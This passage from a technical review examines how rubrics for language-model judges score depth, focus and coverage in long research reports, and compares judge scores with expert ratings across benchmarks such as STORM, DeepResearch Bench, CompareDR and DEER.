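ProxyQA's scale has full descriptions, but several of them mainly restate the label. For example, an "average" report addresses the question "adequately but not exceptionally". When five postgraduate students used this scale to compare reports by GPT-4-Turbo and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, two students preferred the same report about 52% of the time, little better than chance. The scale may not have caused the disagreement, since the reports could have been about equally good. But graders need precise descriptions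 most when reports are close in quality, and this scale has few.

Loose wording leaves room for expertise. An editor who has seen hundreds of Wikipedia articles has some idea of what good coverage means there, and teachers who grade together can agree on what "good" means without writing it down. However, the Wikipedia editors who rated STORM's articles agreed only weakly, even with seven descriptions per criterion. A judge model has even less to rely on, because it can't ask a colleague what the rubric's writer meant.

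### Writing levels that a judge can apply

The obvious remedy is to describe things that a grader can point to. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (2025) compares ways of detecting wrong answers from models that work from retrieved documents. For questions about medical research, its Prometheus 2 rubric gives a 4 to a response with only minor issues, such as "occasional missing caveats", imprecise technical terms or slight extrapolation from the evidence. A judge can look for a missing caveat and quote the sentence that needed one. The boundary between a 3 and a 4 is still unclear because it depends so much on words like "occasional" and "slight", but this description is far more informative than "good accuracy" would be.

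Rubrics can also define organization more concretely. One rubric in *PReMISE* (2026), a paper that treats rubrics for judge models as measurement specifications, requires the response to introduce each concept "immediately before its first use". A grader can check this by finding the first use of each term, which is easier than deciding whether a text is "well organized". But the requirement is narrower, and a badly organized report could still meet it.

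*PReMISE* also lists common faults in rubrics and ways to repair them. The last column of this table, which isn't from the paper, illustrates how each repair might apply to long reports.

| Repair | Fault in the rubric | Possible use with reports |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | It mixes several qualities | Take "in-depth exploration" out of the coverage question |
| Do-not-reward clause | The judge rewards surface features such as length or formatting | Give no credit for depth because of length, headings or the number of citations |
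| False-positive anchor | A known trick fools the judge | Describe a report that is full of technical terms but explains none of them, and assign it a low score |
| Non-compensation rule | Other strengths make up for a core failure | Cap the overall score if the report doesn't answer the question |
| Applicability gate | The judge applies it where it is irrelevant | Skip coverage when grading a single passage |

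In the paper's example of a non-compensation rule, the total can't exceed 2 if the score for correctness is below 3, however good the rest is. A rule like this is easy to apply, but one point on correctness can change the total by several points. It suits a failure that would make the report useless, but would be excessive for a digression.

Decomposition can also improve individual levels. STORM's level 3 for coverage, which also mentions unnecessary details, could become "covers most main aspects but omits at least one". Unnecessary details would then count only under focus. If each level differs from the next in one respect, a grader has one question to answer at each step, and a writer who gets a 3 knows what would have earned a 4.

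A scale can have more or fewer than five levels. The judge's prompt in the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of multilingual language models, has slots for the lowest and highest scores, so the same prompt works with shorter or longer scales. If the rubric's writer can't say what separates two adjacent levels, merging them is probably better than separating them with a vague adjective. But fewer levels produce more ties. On a three-level scale, most reports from competent systems might get the same score, which wouldn't show which ones are better.

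### Testing and revising a rubric

Even a carefully worded scale usually needs a trial. In a sensible trial, two people separately grade the same small set of reports, including some weak ones, and then compare the scores that differ. If one gave a 2 and the other a 4, they can ask which words in the rubric each relied on. They may have read the report differently, but often they will have read the rubric differently, in which case its wording needs to change.

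*iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that supports this kind of revision. A user describes a writing task and drafts a rubric with three to six levels, with optional suggestions from a language model. The model then uses a "rubric-of-rubrics" to grade the draft on whether its criteria match the task, whether its levels form a clear progression, and whether its language describes the work or just expresses an opinion of it. The user can click on a level to see why the rubric got that score or why it didn't get a higher one, and can ask for a version that would reach a higher level. By these standards, Co-STORM's depth scale would probably lose points for its levels and its language.

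When the rubric is ready, the user applies it to a piece of writing in the same tool. Bai and colleagues expect users to revise the rubric when they disagree with a score, notice that it omits an important quality, or see many borderline drafts placed at the same level. The last reason would have applied to STORM, whose coverage scores clustered near the top. A stricter top level might have separated the articles. Bai and colleagues also cite earlier research in which evaluators added, split and rewrote criteria as they saw more outputs. Some standards only become clear to people when they read a text that breaks them, so a rubric written entirely in advance is likely to miss a few.

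To test iRULER, the researchers had 36 people write two rubrics each from scratch, one for social media advertisements and one for student speeches. A third used iRULER, a third saw only scores and a read-only version of the rubric-of-rubrics, and a third got a score with a general comment. Bai and colleagues report that iRULER led to better rubrics than the alternatives, but a language model graded the rubrics by the same standards that had guided the feedback. The experiment therefore shows that people can use the feedback to meet those standards, but not that the resulting rubrics produce more accurate grades. Two English tutors checked the model's grading, but they rated essays rather than rubrics because rubric experts were hard to recruit.

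In a separate check, GPT-4.1 graded 640 short essays by English learners five times each, using a rubric adapted from a well-known one for such essays. The table shows how closely the five runs agreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha) and how closely the model's average scores agreed with experts' scores (weighted kappa).

| Criterion | Agreement between runs | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
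| Content | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Organization | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Vocabulary | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Language use | 0.92 | 0.66 |

Content is the criterion closest to focus and depth, and it has the lowest figure in both columns. The model's content scores were still fairly repeatable, so repeatable scores don't prove that the judge understands a criterion as experts do. These essays were only 200 to 300 words long, and content is probably harder to judge in a long report.

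Proofreading alone can fix some faults in a rubric. In the outline rubric in *AgentCPM-Report*, the level 3 description for hierarchy is an exact copy of the one for logical coherence. It covers the order of topics and the transitions between them, but not how subtopics fit under main topics. A judge that follows it would give a middling hierarchy score based on order and transitions, and nobody may notice in a training run that makes thousands of such judgments.

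### A depth scale rewritten

The following scale is an untested illustration. It applies only to the topics the report discusses, and the choice of topics falls under coverage. The judge first lists the report's main topics, skipping any irrelevant to the question. For each topic, it notes whether the report explains how or why something happens, whether it supports the explanation with specific evidence, and whether it discusses a limit, an objection or a conflicting result. The judge then picks a level.

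| Score | Illustrative level description for depth |
|---|---|
| 1 | Explains fewer than half of its main topics and only describes the others |
| 2 | Explains at least half of its main topics, but not all |
| 3 | Explains every main topic, but gives no specific evidence for at least one |
| 4 | Explains every main topic with specific evidence, but discusses no limit, objection or conflicting result for at least one |
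| 5 | Explains every main topic with specific evidence and discusses a limit, objection or conflicting result for each |

The prompt would also specify that missing topics don't lower the score, and that length, headings and the number of citations don't raise it. If two judges disagree, comparing their lists and notes can show where.

The first heat pump report has one main topic, efficiency at low temperatures. It explains why output falls, gives field measurements and covers the engineers' disputes, so it gets a 5, whereas Co-STORM's scale would give it a 2. The second version cuts this material to three pages and adds a paragraph each on insulation, noise and installation costs. If the new paragraphs only describe their topics, the report explains one main topic out of four and gets a 1. That is too harsh, because the report still has three good pages on efficiency and would have scored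 higher without the other topics.

A trial would reveal this problem, and defining "main topic" can fix it. Suppose the rubric counts a topic as main only if it gets at least 300 words. The short paragraphs no longer count, and the score depends on the three pages about efficiency. The report gets a 5 if it still includes the engineers' disputes, or a 4 if it has neither these nor any other limit or objection. Having a minimum matters more than its exact value, but a writer who knew it could keep weak topics just below it.

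A writer could also game level 5 by adding a sentence to each topic saying that some experts disagree. The rubric could require the report to give the experts' reasons, which is harder to fake. Other weaknesses have no simple fix. The judge still has to decide what counts as an explanation, and an adequate explanation scores the same as a brilliant one. A grader who thinks of depth mainly as insight would find the scale too mechanical, and might reasonably accept less agreement between judges to get a scale that rewards insight.

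## Studies that compare model scores with human ratings of reports

Even with a carefully written rubric, a model judge may give a report a 4 for depth when an expert would give it a different score. To check for this, researchers need people to rate the same reports on the same criterion. Few studies have done this for focus or depth. Studies more commonly ask people which report is better overall, and a judge can often predict their answer without measuring focus or depth well.

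### Focus and coverage in STORM's articles

Shao and colleagues compared STORM with a simpler system that searches for the topic, writes an outline, and then searches again for each section heading. Prometheus scored both systems' articles on 100 topics with the five-level rubric. The ten Wikipedia editors rated articles on 20 topics with the seven-level version, and two editors rated each pair of articles. The last column shows how closely the editors agreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha).

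| Criterion | Judge: simpler system | Judge: STORM | Editors: simpler system | Editors: STORM | p-value, editors | Alpha, editors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 4.09 | 4.45 | 3.93 | 4.15 | 0.347 | 0.256 |
| Coverage | 4.70 | 4.88 | 3.58 | 4.00 | 0.084 | 0.346 |
| Organization | 4.79 | 4.82 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 0.005 | 0.221 |
| Interest | 3.90 | 3.99 | 3.63 | 4.03 | 0.077 | 0.349 |

The judge gave STORM its largest gain in focus and almost none in organization, while the editors gave it their largest gain in organization and their smallest in focus. The judge's gains were statistically significant for every criterion except organization, the only one where the editors' gain was significant.

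The editors and the judge probably do disagree about organization. The p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.3 points for the editors' gain of 0.75. The judge's gain of 0.03 would be about 0.05 if its scale were stretched evenly to seven levels, which is well below that range. The judge had little room to reward better organization because it already gave the simpler system 4.79 out of 5. It also scored STORM slightly higher without the outline step (4.87) than with it, which makes its organization scores hard to trust.

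The editors gave too few ratings of focus to contradict the judge. With a p-value of 0.347, a gap of this size could easily arise by chance, but that doesn't show that the two systems were equally focused. The 95% interval for the editors' gain runs from about −0.25 to 0.7. It includes both zero and the judge's gain of 0.36, which is about 0.54 when stretched the same way. The stretching is only approximate, because the levels of the two scales don't line up evenly.

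The editors' low agreement only partly explains the uncertainty. The editors' average ratings of the systems differ most clearly on organization, even though they agreed least about it. Averaging 40 ratings per system cancels much of the disagreement between individuals, so a large difference can still show, but the difference in focus was smaller.

Because the two scales share wording, they can also be compared without stretching. An editor who rated an article below 4 for coverage chose a description that the judge's scale either puts at 2 or lower or leaves out. For coverage, 32.5% of the editors' ratings of STORM's articles were below 4. The judge can't have scored more than 4% of the articles at 2 or lower, because its average would then have been below 4.88. For focus, 35% of the editors' ratings were below 4, while the judge's average of 4.45 allows at most 18% at 2 or lower. The judge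 was therefore much more lenient than the editors on both criteria, even if it was right about which system was better. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may overrate machine-written text.

Some of the articles' faults may have been hard for the judge to detect. The editors made 11 comments about STORM connecting unrelated facts or sources. In a separate check of citations, one of the researchers found that the article on LK-99, the supposed superconductor, compared the material's performance with the graphics of the video game *Battlefield 2042* and cited a guide to the game's settings. A human reader sees at once that the game doesn't belong in the article, but a small evaluator model might accept the comparison because the sentence presents the game as relevant.

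These published figures are averages for each system, so they can't show whether the judge and the editors rated the same articles as unfocused. That would require comparing their scores article by article, and the trimming described earlier makes the comparison even harder.

### Depth in Co-STORM's reports and in its users' ratings

Jiang and colleagues did measure depth separately, both in a model's scores and in people's ratings. The model, Prometheus 2, scored finished reports from sessions in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played the user. The volunteers mentioned earlier rated their experience rather than the reports. Each looked for information once with Co-STORM and once with either Google or a chatbot with web search. The results cover 19 of the 20 volunteers because one left no usage record.

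| Criterion | Model's scores for reports: chatbot, Co-STORM | Users' ratings: chatbot, Co-STORM | Users' ratings: Google, Co-STORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 3.57, 3.78 | 3.89, 4.22 (p = 0.081) | 3.90, 4.00 (p = 0.758) |
| Breadth | 3.50, 3.79 | 3.11, 4.22 (p = 0.013) | 3.60, 4.10 (p = 0.096) |
| Depth | 3.26, 3.77 | 3.11, 4.00 (p = 0.069) | 3.10, 4.00 (p = 0.081) |

Co-STORM scores higher in every comparison, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that the human results for breadth and depth match the automatic ones. The results agree in direction, but Co-STORM's significant advantage was in depth in the model's scores and in breadth among the users who compared it with the chatbot. That group had nine users, so this difference could easily be due to chance. For depth, five of them rated Co-STORM higher, three rated the chatbot higher, and one rated them equally.

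The users also knew which system they were using. Someone who enjoyed watching several AI agents discuss a topic might rate the whole session highly, including its depth. A session could also feel deep because the user asked good follow-up questions, even if the final report was shallow. These ratings are useful evidence about Co-STORM as a way of learning, but they hardly test whether Prometheus 2 can distinguish deep reports from shallow ones.

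### Depth as chains of connected facts

*DRBench Pro* provides the most direct evidence on depth, because its developers had experts rate the depth of the same reports that a model had judged. However, the model only decides whether a report contains certain facts, rather than scoring depth from 1 to 5, and a formula turns those decisions into scores for breadth and depth.

The facts come from Wikipedia. For each topic, a model follows links from the main article to related articles, up to three links away, and arranges them as a tree. Each link becomes a requirement that the report explain how the two articles' subjects are related. A research question has about 300 of these requirements, and the report writer sees none of them. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, marks each one as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, and only fully satisfied ones count.

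Breadth depends on how many of the tree's main branches the report covers, and depth on how far it follows them. For example, one question asks about the history of roguelikes, a genre of video game named after the 1980 game *Rogue*. One chain of requirements starts with *Rogue* as the genre's forerunner, continues to its rule that death is permanent, and ends with the players who copied their saved games to get around that rule. A report that covers all three gets full credit, but one that skips permanent death gets less credit for mentioning the copying. The formula also gives more weight to the branches that a report develops best, so a report can score well for depth without treating every branch equally.

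To test the formula, the researchers chose 12 questions and six reports on each. Three experts rated each of the 72 reports for breadth, depth and overall quality on a scale from 1 to 10. The table shows how closely the automatic scores' ranking of the six reports on each question matched the ranking from the experts' average ratings (Spearman correlation, averaged over the 12 questions).

| Experts' rating | Full formula | Simpler formula |
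|---|---|---|
| Breadth | 0.777 | 0.592 (coverage of branches) |
| Depth | 0.813 | 0.664 (pairs of facts on the same path) |
| Overall quality | 0.833 | 0.597 (share of all requirements met) |

These correlations are too high to be an accident of the small number of reports per question. If the six reports were ranked at random, the average correlation over 12 questions would be close to zero, with a standard error of about 0.13. Smaller differences between formulas are less certain. For example, removing the penalty for missing links lowered the correlation for depth only from 0.813 to 0.761.

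The result for depth is encouraging because the experts rated it independently. They didn't know which system had written a report, and they saw neither the automatic scores nor one another's ratings. If they had been shown the automatic scores and asked whether they agreed, they might have approved any score that wasn't clearly wrong. A high approval rate would then be weak evidence that they would have given the same scores themselves.

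It is less clear whether the formula measures depth separately from general quality. Experts who like a report may rate it highly on everything, in which case any good measure of quality would correlate with their depth ratings. The breadth and depth scores do differ somewhat. Across the 16 systems in the main evaluation, the two rankings correlate at 0.76, and Perplexity's deep research system ranks third for depth but eleventh for breadth. A stricter test would check whether the depth score predicts the experts' depth ratings better than the breadth score does.

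The formula also defines depth more narrowly than most people do. A report could state many connected facts about *Rogue* without explaining why permanent death makes the game tense, and it would still score well if those facts were on the list. In these 72 reports, the systems that followed chains of facts further were apparently also the ones experts found deeper, but this may not hold for a writer who adds facts just to raise the score. The formula doesn't measure focus, since no requirement concerns what a report should leave out.

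The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was fairly accurate in its individual decisions. On 3,695 requirements from 12 reports, it reached a macro-F1 of 0.893 against labels that people had assigned and checked. Two people who labeled the same requirements agreed with a kappa of 0.841 before a third person settled their disagreements. The judge may not be as accurate when it gives five-level scores as it is on checklist items.

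### Scoring against a reference report

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a method that is closer to an ordinary rubric but adapts it to each question. Experts wrote the benchmark's 100 research tasks, which cover 22 fields and are half in Chinese and half in English. The method grades reports on comprehensiveness, insight or depth, instruction-following and readability. It defines depth as analyzing causes, impacts and trends and offering valuable insights. Instruction-following is the criterion closest to focus because it includes keeping to the research topic, but it also includes answering every part of the question.

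The judge model first reads the task and sets a weight for each of the four qualities. It does this several times, and the method averages the weights. The judge then writes a list of weighted criteria for each quality. For a task about how remote work affects commercial property in American cities, one criterion is whether the report examines differences between cities. The criteria are specific to the task, but the score levels are still generic. On every criterion, 4 to 6 out of 10 is "average" and 6 to 8 is "good", with no description of what an average or good treatment of the topic would contain.

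In preliminary tests, Du and colleagues found that judges gave almost every report a high score when they read it alone. They therefore have the judge read each report beside a reference report on the same task and score both on every criterion. The final score is the report's weighted total divided by the sum of both reports' weighted totals.

An example in the judge's prompt, a task on whether to invest in suburban charging stations for electric cars, gives weights of 0.30 for comprehensiveness, 0.35 for insight, 0.20 for instruction-following and 0.15 for readability. If the judge scores a report 6, 8, 9 and 7 in that order, and the reference 8, 8, 9 and 8, the weighted totals are 7.45 and 8.20. The report's final score is then 7.45 divided by 15.65, or 47.6 out of 100.

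A score of 50 therefore means that the report is as good as the reference, not that it earned half the available points. A report that scores 47 has about 89% as many points as the reference. AgentCPM-Report's system scored 52.64 for insight on this benchmark, which means the judge considered its reports slightly more insightful than the references. The scores also depend on how good the references are, so they can't be compared with scores from a version of the benchmark that uses different references.

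All the reference reports came from Google's Gemini deep research system, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same Gemini system scored highest, at 48.88, ahead of OpenAI's at 46.98. The judge may have given higher scores to reports that resembled Gemini's writing or the reference report it compared them with. Comparing its scores with human ratings is one way to check for this bias.

### How closely the relative scores match experts

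Du and colleagues collected ratings of reports from four systems on each of the 50 Chinese tasks. Three experts rated the four reports on each task, and more than 70 people with master's degrees took part. The researchers estimate that a thorough review takes 30 to 60 minutes per report. Their experts spent an average of 1.5 hours on all four, or about 22 minutes each, which suggests that many of them didn't read every report thoroughly.

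The experts rated overall quality and the four individual qualities, but the agreement figures are for overall quality. The table compares the full method with simpler versions. The first column gives pairwise agreement with the experts' average. The second gives the correlation between scores for the four reports on each task, and the third gives the correlation between the four systems' average scores.

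| Method | Pairwise agreement | Correlation within tasks | Correlation between systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 71.3% | 0.60 | 0.995 |
| Without weights | 71.1% | 0.59 | 0.997 |
| Same criteria for every task | 68.3% | 0.58 | 0.987 |
| Without a reference report | 66.6% | 0.58 | 0.975 |
| Simple scoring prompt | 58.9% | 0.40 | 0.989 |
| Agreement between experts | 68.4% | | |

The full method clearly improves on a simple scoring prompt. The reference report and the task-specific criteria both seem to help. The weights make almost no difference, so someone using this method could probably leave them out. With 300 pairs of reports, each percentage has a margin of error of at least five points, so the smaller differences might be due to chance.

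The correlations between systems are nearly perfect, but they are based on only four systems, and even the simple prompt gets 0.989. If the experts had considered Google's and OpenAI's systems equally good and otherwise agreed with the published averages, the correlation would still be 0.98, because it mostly reflects the gap between those two systems and the two weaker ones. It is some evidence that the Gemini judge didn't wildly favor Gemini's reports, but it can't rule out a preference large enough to decide first place.

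The correlations within tasks are a stricter test, but the researchers computed them on only 37 of the 50 tasks. They left out the other 13 because the experts' scores for the same report varied too much to show real differences between the four reports. Excluding these tasks is reasonable for testing whether the judge can follow a clear human verdict. But someone using the judge won't know in advance which tasks are like this, and will get a score that looks reliable for every report.

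The judge agreed with the experts slightly more often than the experts agreed with one another (71.3% against 68.4%). The difference is within the margin of error, and the earlier caution about a similar result in *The Alien Space of Science* applies here.

Other judge models did about as well under the same method. OpenAI's o4-mini reached 70.9% agreement, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 70.8%, and OpenAI's o3 68.1%. Their costs differed much more, from 4 cents per task for o4-mini to 47 cents for Claude. Swapping the order of the two reports in the prompt lowered Gemini's agreement slightly, to 69.6%.

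None of this shows how well the method measures insight. Its overall score could match experts' ratings because it captures comprehensiveness, or because better systems tend to be better at everything. The qualities also overlap, since the prompt that sets the weights defines comprehensiveness as the "breadth, depth, and relevance" of the information. More detailed information could therefore raise a report's scores for both comprehensiveness and insight. In benchmark tables based on this method, the insight scores are less well tested than the total.

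### Agreement on the whole report and on its reasoning

*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement between the model judge and a human reader on separate qualities. One member of the project team read 80 pairs of reports without seeing which systems had written them or what the judge had decided. For each pair, the reader chose the better report or a tie, first overall and then on five qualities. The pairs came from 40 questions, 20 in Chinese and 20 in English, with two pairs per question.

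The researchers compared four ways of judging the same pairs. The first, their own hybrid method, scores each report from 1 to 5 on specific requirements and compares the two reports directly on qualities such as reasoning and readability. It also checks important claims against outside sources. The second has GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, judge the full reports directly. The third, OpenRS, has the same model invent criteria after reading the two reports. The fourth applies whatever method the question's original benchmark used, such as the one from Du and colleagues.

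| Method | Pairs that match the reader's choice | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 69 of 80 (86%) | 0.75 |
| Direct judgment by GPT-5.5 | 67 of 80 (84%) | 0.71 |
| OpenRS | 63 of 80 (79%) | 0.63 |
| Original benchmark's method | 51 of 80 (64%) | 0.37 |

The hybrid method beat direct judgment by just two pairs. The 95% interval for the difference runs from almost 4 points in favor of direct judgment to almost 9 points in favor of the hybrid. In the main evaluation of nine systems, the hybrid method used an average of about 1.9 million tokens per report, so it is hard to justify if the only goal is to predict which report a reader will prefer. It may still be worth using for someone who also needs to know why the reader would prefer that report.

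Most of the hybrid method's errors involved ties. The method picked a winner in all seven pairs that the reader called a tie. When the reader preferred one report, the method matched that preference in 69 of 73 cases, or 95%. It would therefore be reliable when one report is clearly better, but misleading when two reports are about equally good.

Agreement was lower for every separate quality than for the reports as a whole.

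| Quality | What it includes | Agreement with the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Depth of analysis, assumptions and sound inferences | 79% |
| Synthesis | How well the report combines its findings to answer the question | 73% |
| Readability | Organization, clarity and ease of reading | 68% |
| Responsiveness | Meeting the question's requirements, including coverage | 65% |
| Evidence | Quality of sources and support for claims | 59% |

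Reasoning is the criterion closest to depth, and its 79% agreement is the highest of the five. With 80 pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 69% to 86%, so the lead over synthesis could be due to chance. The method judges reasoning by comparing two reports, so the 79% doesn't apply to a prompt that asks for a depth score from 1 to 5.

Focus has no category of its own. The closest is responsiveness, which mostly covers whether a report supplies what the question asked for. The 65% is therefore at best indirect evidence about focus, and it is not very encouraging.

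A judge can match a reader's overall choice more often than it matches any of the reader's reasons for it, perhaps partly because in many pairs one report is better in several ways. The judge can then be wrong about one of these qualities and still pick the right report. The reader may also have been less sure about separate qualities than about the overall choice. Only one person rated the pairs, so we can't tell how often a second reader would have disagreed, and therefore how much better a judge could have done.

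Using a team member as the reader could also have introduced bias, because several of the researchers worked on LongCat-DeepResearch, a system that came a close second in the benchmark's main ranking. The reports were anonymous, but someone familiar with a system might recognize its style or share its developers' idea of a good report. Readers from outside the project would have made the result more convincing.

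### Revisions that change the analysis but not the topics

Reports from different systems usually differ in many ways at once, so agreement on them reveals little about any particular quality. Wu and colleagues ran a second experiment with smaller and more controlled differences. They took one report on each of the 40 questions and produced three revisions: one better, one worse, and one different but equally good. Three people reviewed the plans for these changes, an AI system called Codex Astra made the changes, and a human review confirmed that each revision had turned out as intended.

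The changes mostly affected analysis, synthesis, presentation and how cautiously a report stated its claims. The researchers tried to keep the facts and the range of topics the same. This suits a test of depth, because a judge can't succeed just by noticing that one version covers more topics.

The experiment also allows a fair test of five-level scores against direct comparisons. In one version of the method, the researchers turned every guideline for comparing two reports into a scale from 1 to 5, and the judge scored each report by itself. This version used the same judge model, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, and the same criteria as the hybrid method. The researchers then checked whether each revision scored higher than, lower than or about the same as the original report.

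| Method | Better revisions recognized | Worse revisions recognized | Equal revisions recognized | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 32 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 26 of 39 | 65% |
| Scores from 1 to 5 only | 6 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 29 of 39 | 41% |
| Method from Du and colleagues | 12 of 40 | 20 of 40 | 17 of 39 | 41% |
| Original benchmark's method | 21 of 40 | 16 of 40 | 6 of 39 | 36% |

Scoring from 1 to 5 missed 34 of the 40 improvements. Always giving the same answer would be right about a third of the time, so 41% accuracy is poor. All these figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the smallest score change that would count as real by testing cutoffs on the same revisions.

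A likely reason is that each level covers a wide range of quality. A report that earns a 4 for its analysis may still deserve a 4 after someone improves it, because it doesn't yet meet the description of a 5. When the judge compares reports side by side, it can pick the one with the better analysis without scoring either. The method from Du and colleagues also puts two reports in the prompt, but the second is always the reference. The judge never sees the original and the revision together, so the improvement can only appear as a slightly higher score out of 10.

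For depth, though, direct comparison helped much less than the totals suggest. The researchers separately analyzed only the quality that each change had targeted. On reasoning, the hybrid method, which let the judge compare both versions of a report, matched the human verdict in 32 of 56 cases (57%), and the 1-to-5 version did so in 27 (48%). On readability, the hybrid matched it in 21 of 25 cases and the 1-to-5 version in 6. Most of the hybrid's advantage therefore came from detecting changes in readability.

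## Experiments that change the rubric, the scale or the report

Comparing a judge model's scores with experts' scores shows how well the whole method works, but not which part of the prompt made the difference. To find that out, researchers keep the reports and human ratings fixed and change one thing about the rubric. They can also keep the rubric fixed and damage the reports in specific ways, so they know in advance which scores should fall.

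### One component at a time

*DEER*, the benchmark of expert reports, describes the most detailed experiment on rubrics for long reports. It used 15 research tasks from five fields, with three reports per task written by deep research systems. Two experts in the relevant field rated each of the 45 reports for overall quality from 1 to 5. They spent an average of 1.5 hours per report, about four times as long as the experts who rated reports for Du and colleagues.

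Five judge models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then graded the same reports in four ways. In the first, they gave only an overall score. In the second, they scored five qualities, such as meeting the request and sound analysis. For the third, the researchers divided these qualities into 101 small items, each scored from 1 to 10. For the fourth, they added guidance that experts had written for each task.

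Of the 101 items, 66 concern coverage, meaning whether everything required is present, and 35 concern quality, meaning how well the report handles what it contains. This split is close to the distinction between coverage and depth, though quality also includes clarity and style. For introductions, a coverage item requires the topic, the problem, its significance and enough background, while a quality item requires each of these to be specific. A report that lacks a core component can get at most a 6 on a coverage item. On a quality item, a 5 or 6 means the standard of a well-written master's thesis, and a 9 or 10 means that of a leading journal.

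The same items apply to every task, so requirements specific to a task's subject go in its guidance. One task is about value iteration, a method of solving step-by-step decision problems by repeatedly improving an estimate. Its guidance has 12 statements. One requires a proof that each repetition shrinks the error by at least a fixed factor, and another requires an example in which the method fails to converge that way. The guidance also limits an item's score to 6 if the report fails a statement that applies to that item.

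The table shows the average results for the five judges, with the standard deviation across judges in parentheses. The last two columns show how well the judges agreed with each other.

| What the judge received | Pearson correlation with experts | Pairwise agreement with experts | Krippendorff's alpha, judges | Spearman correlation, judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 0.63 (0.16) | 68% | 0.46 | 0.58 |
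| Five named qualities | 0.66 (0.11) | 77% | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| 101 items | 0.64 (0.12) | 76% | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| 101 items and expert guidance | 0.73 (0.06) | 84% | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| One expert compared with another | 0.81 | 79% | | |

The guidance and the items improved the judge's agreement with experts only when used together. When the researchers kept the guidance and removed the items, the correlation with experts fell back to 0.63, the same as with no rubric. Without this result, the table would suggest that the guidance alone produced the improvement. Perhaps the judge needs the guidance to understand the subject well enough to apply the items, and needs the items to turn a list of missing content into a score.

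These averages are less precise than they look, because each correlation covers just three reports. With three reports and no ties, a Spearman correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. Swapping two neighboring reports on a single task changes a judge's average over the 15 tasks by at least 0.03. The rise in pairwise agreement from 76% to 84% is about four of the 45 pairs per judge. The five judges also graded the same reports, so their results aren't independent. The differences between the first three rows of correlations with experts (0.63, 0.66 and 0.64) therefore mean very little. The gain from guidance is more believable but needs testing on more tasks.

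The choice of judge mattered more than any component of the rubric. With the full rubric and guidance, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 correlated with the experts at 0.81 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 at 0.63. GPT-5-mini reached 0.75 at a sixtieth of Claude Opus 4.1's price for input text.

GPT-5.2's correlation of 0.81 doesn't show that it is as good as an expert, even though two experts correlate with each other at the same level. The researchers compared the judges with the average of two experts, and by the earlier arithmetic a perfect judge would reach roughly 0.95 on that comparison.

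These figures don't validate a score for depth or focus, because the experts rated only overall quality. The guidance probably helps a judge detect a missing explanation. It is less likely to help with focus, because it lists what a report must contain but not what it should leave out.

One statistic isn't enough to measure agreement among judges. When the five qualities replaced the overall score, alpha fell from 0.46 to 0.32, but the Spearman correlation stayed at 0.58. The judges still ranked the reports about as consistently, so they probably differed more in how high or low they scored. Dividing the qualities into 101 items left alpha almost unchanged but made the rankings less consistent. The guidance improved both statistics, though giving judges the same list of requirements could make them agree even if the list were poor.

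### Whose requirements a rubric contains

In *DEER*, one expert wrote the guidance for each task and another reviewed it, but different experts might have required different things. To measure how much this can matter, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricAtlas*, built a checklist rubric from 3,079 Chinese financial reports. They grouped the reports into 99 types, such as studies of oil and gas producers, and identified the analytical questions that recur within each type. One question for oil and gas producers is which capabilities give a company an advantage and whether the advantage can last. A full answer has to name the capabilities, compare the company with named competitors, and discuss what could preserve or erode its lead.

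A typical expert report addressed only 54% of the questions for its type. Three reports together covered 79% on average, and ten covered 96%. The researchers then regraded ten AI systems using only the questions from the one expert report that had inspired each task. Average scores rose by 10.5 points out of 100, and the ranking of the systems changed considerably. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the new ranking and the full checklist's ranking was 0.60, compared with 0.81 for the same number of randomly chosen questions. About half the rise came from keeping more of the common questions, which the systems answered better.

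A depth score based on one expert's requirements therefore partly measures how closely a report matches that expert's approach. Combining requirements from several experts reduces this problem, but it takes a collection of comparable reports, which most research questions don't have.

### How much detail a judge needs

An early experiment suggested that judges need very little detail in their prompts. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) had seven models score short texts that people had already rated, including summaries, conversations and stories. The models judged general quality, then a criterion given only by name, and then the same criterion with a definition and level descriptions. The researchers also calculated each text's perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the text and requires no judging prompt. The table shows correlations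 with the human ratings for six of the models.

| Model | Perplexity | General quality | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Mistral | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Prometheus 2 | 0.33 | | | 0.27 |

Naming the criterion helped GPT-4 Turbo, but adding level descriptions made almost no difference. For Mistral and Prometheus 2, perplexity predicted the human ratings better than the scores the models gave with a full rubric. Several projects later used Prometheus 2 to evaluate long reports.

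These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the models are old and the texts were short. They also depend on the rubrics. One rubric described a level 3 story as one that "roughly makes sense" and a level 4 story as one that "largely makes sense", which gives a judge little help in telling the levels apart. Level descriptions helped most on the two collections of stories, where the average correlations rose from 0.262 to 0.318 and from 0.273 to 0.340. The criteria for these stories included some unusual ones, such as surprise, and a model may not be able to guess from the name what the raters meant. The same may be true of depth, because researchers define it in several ways.

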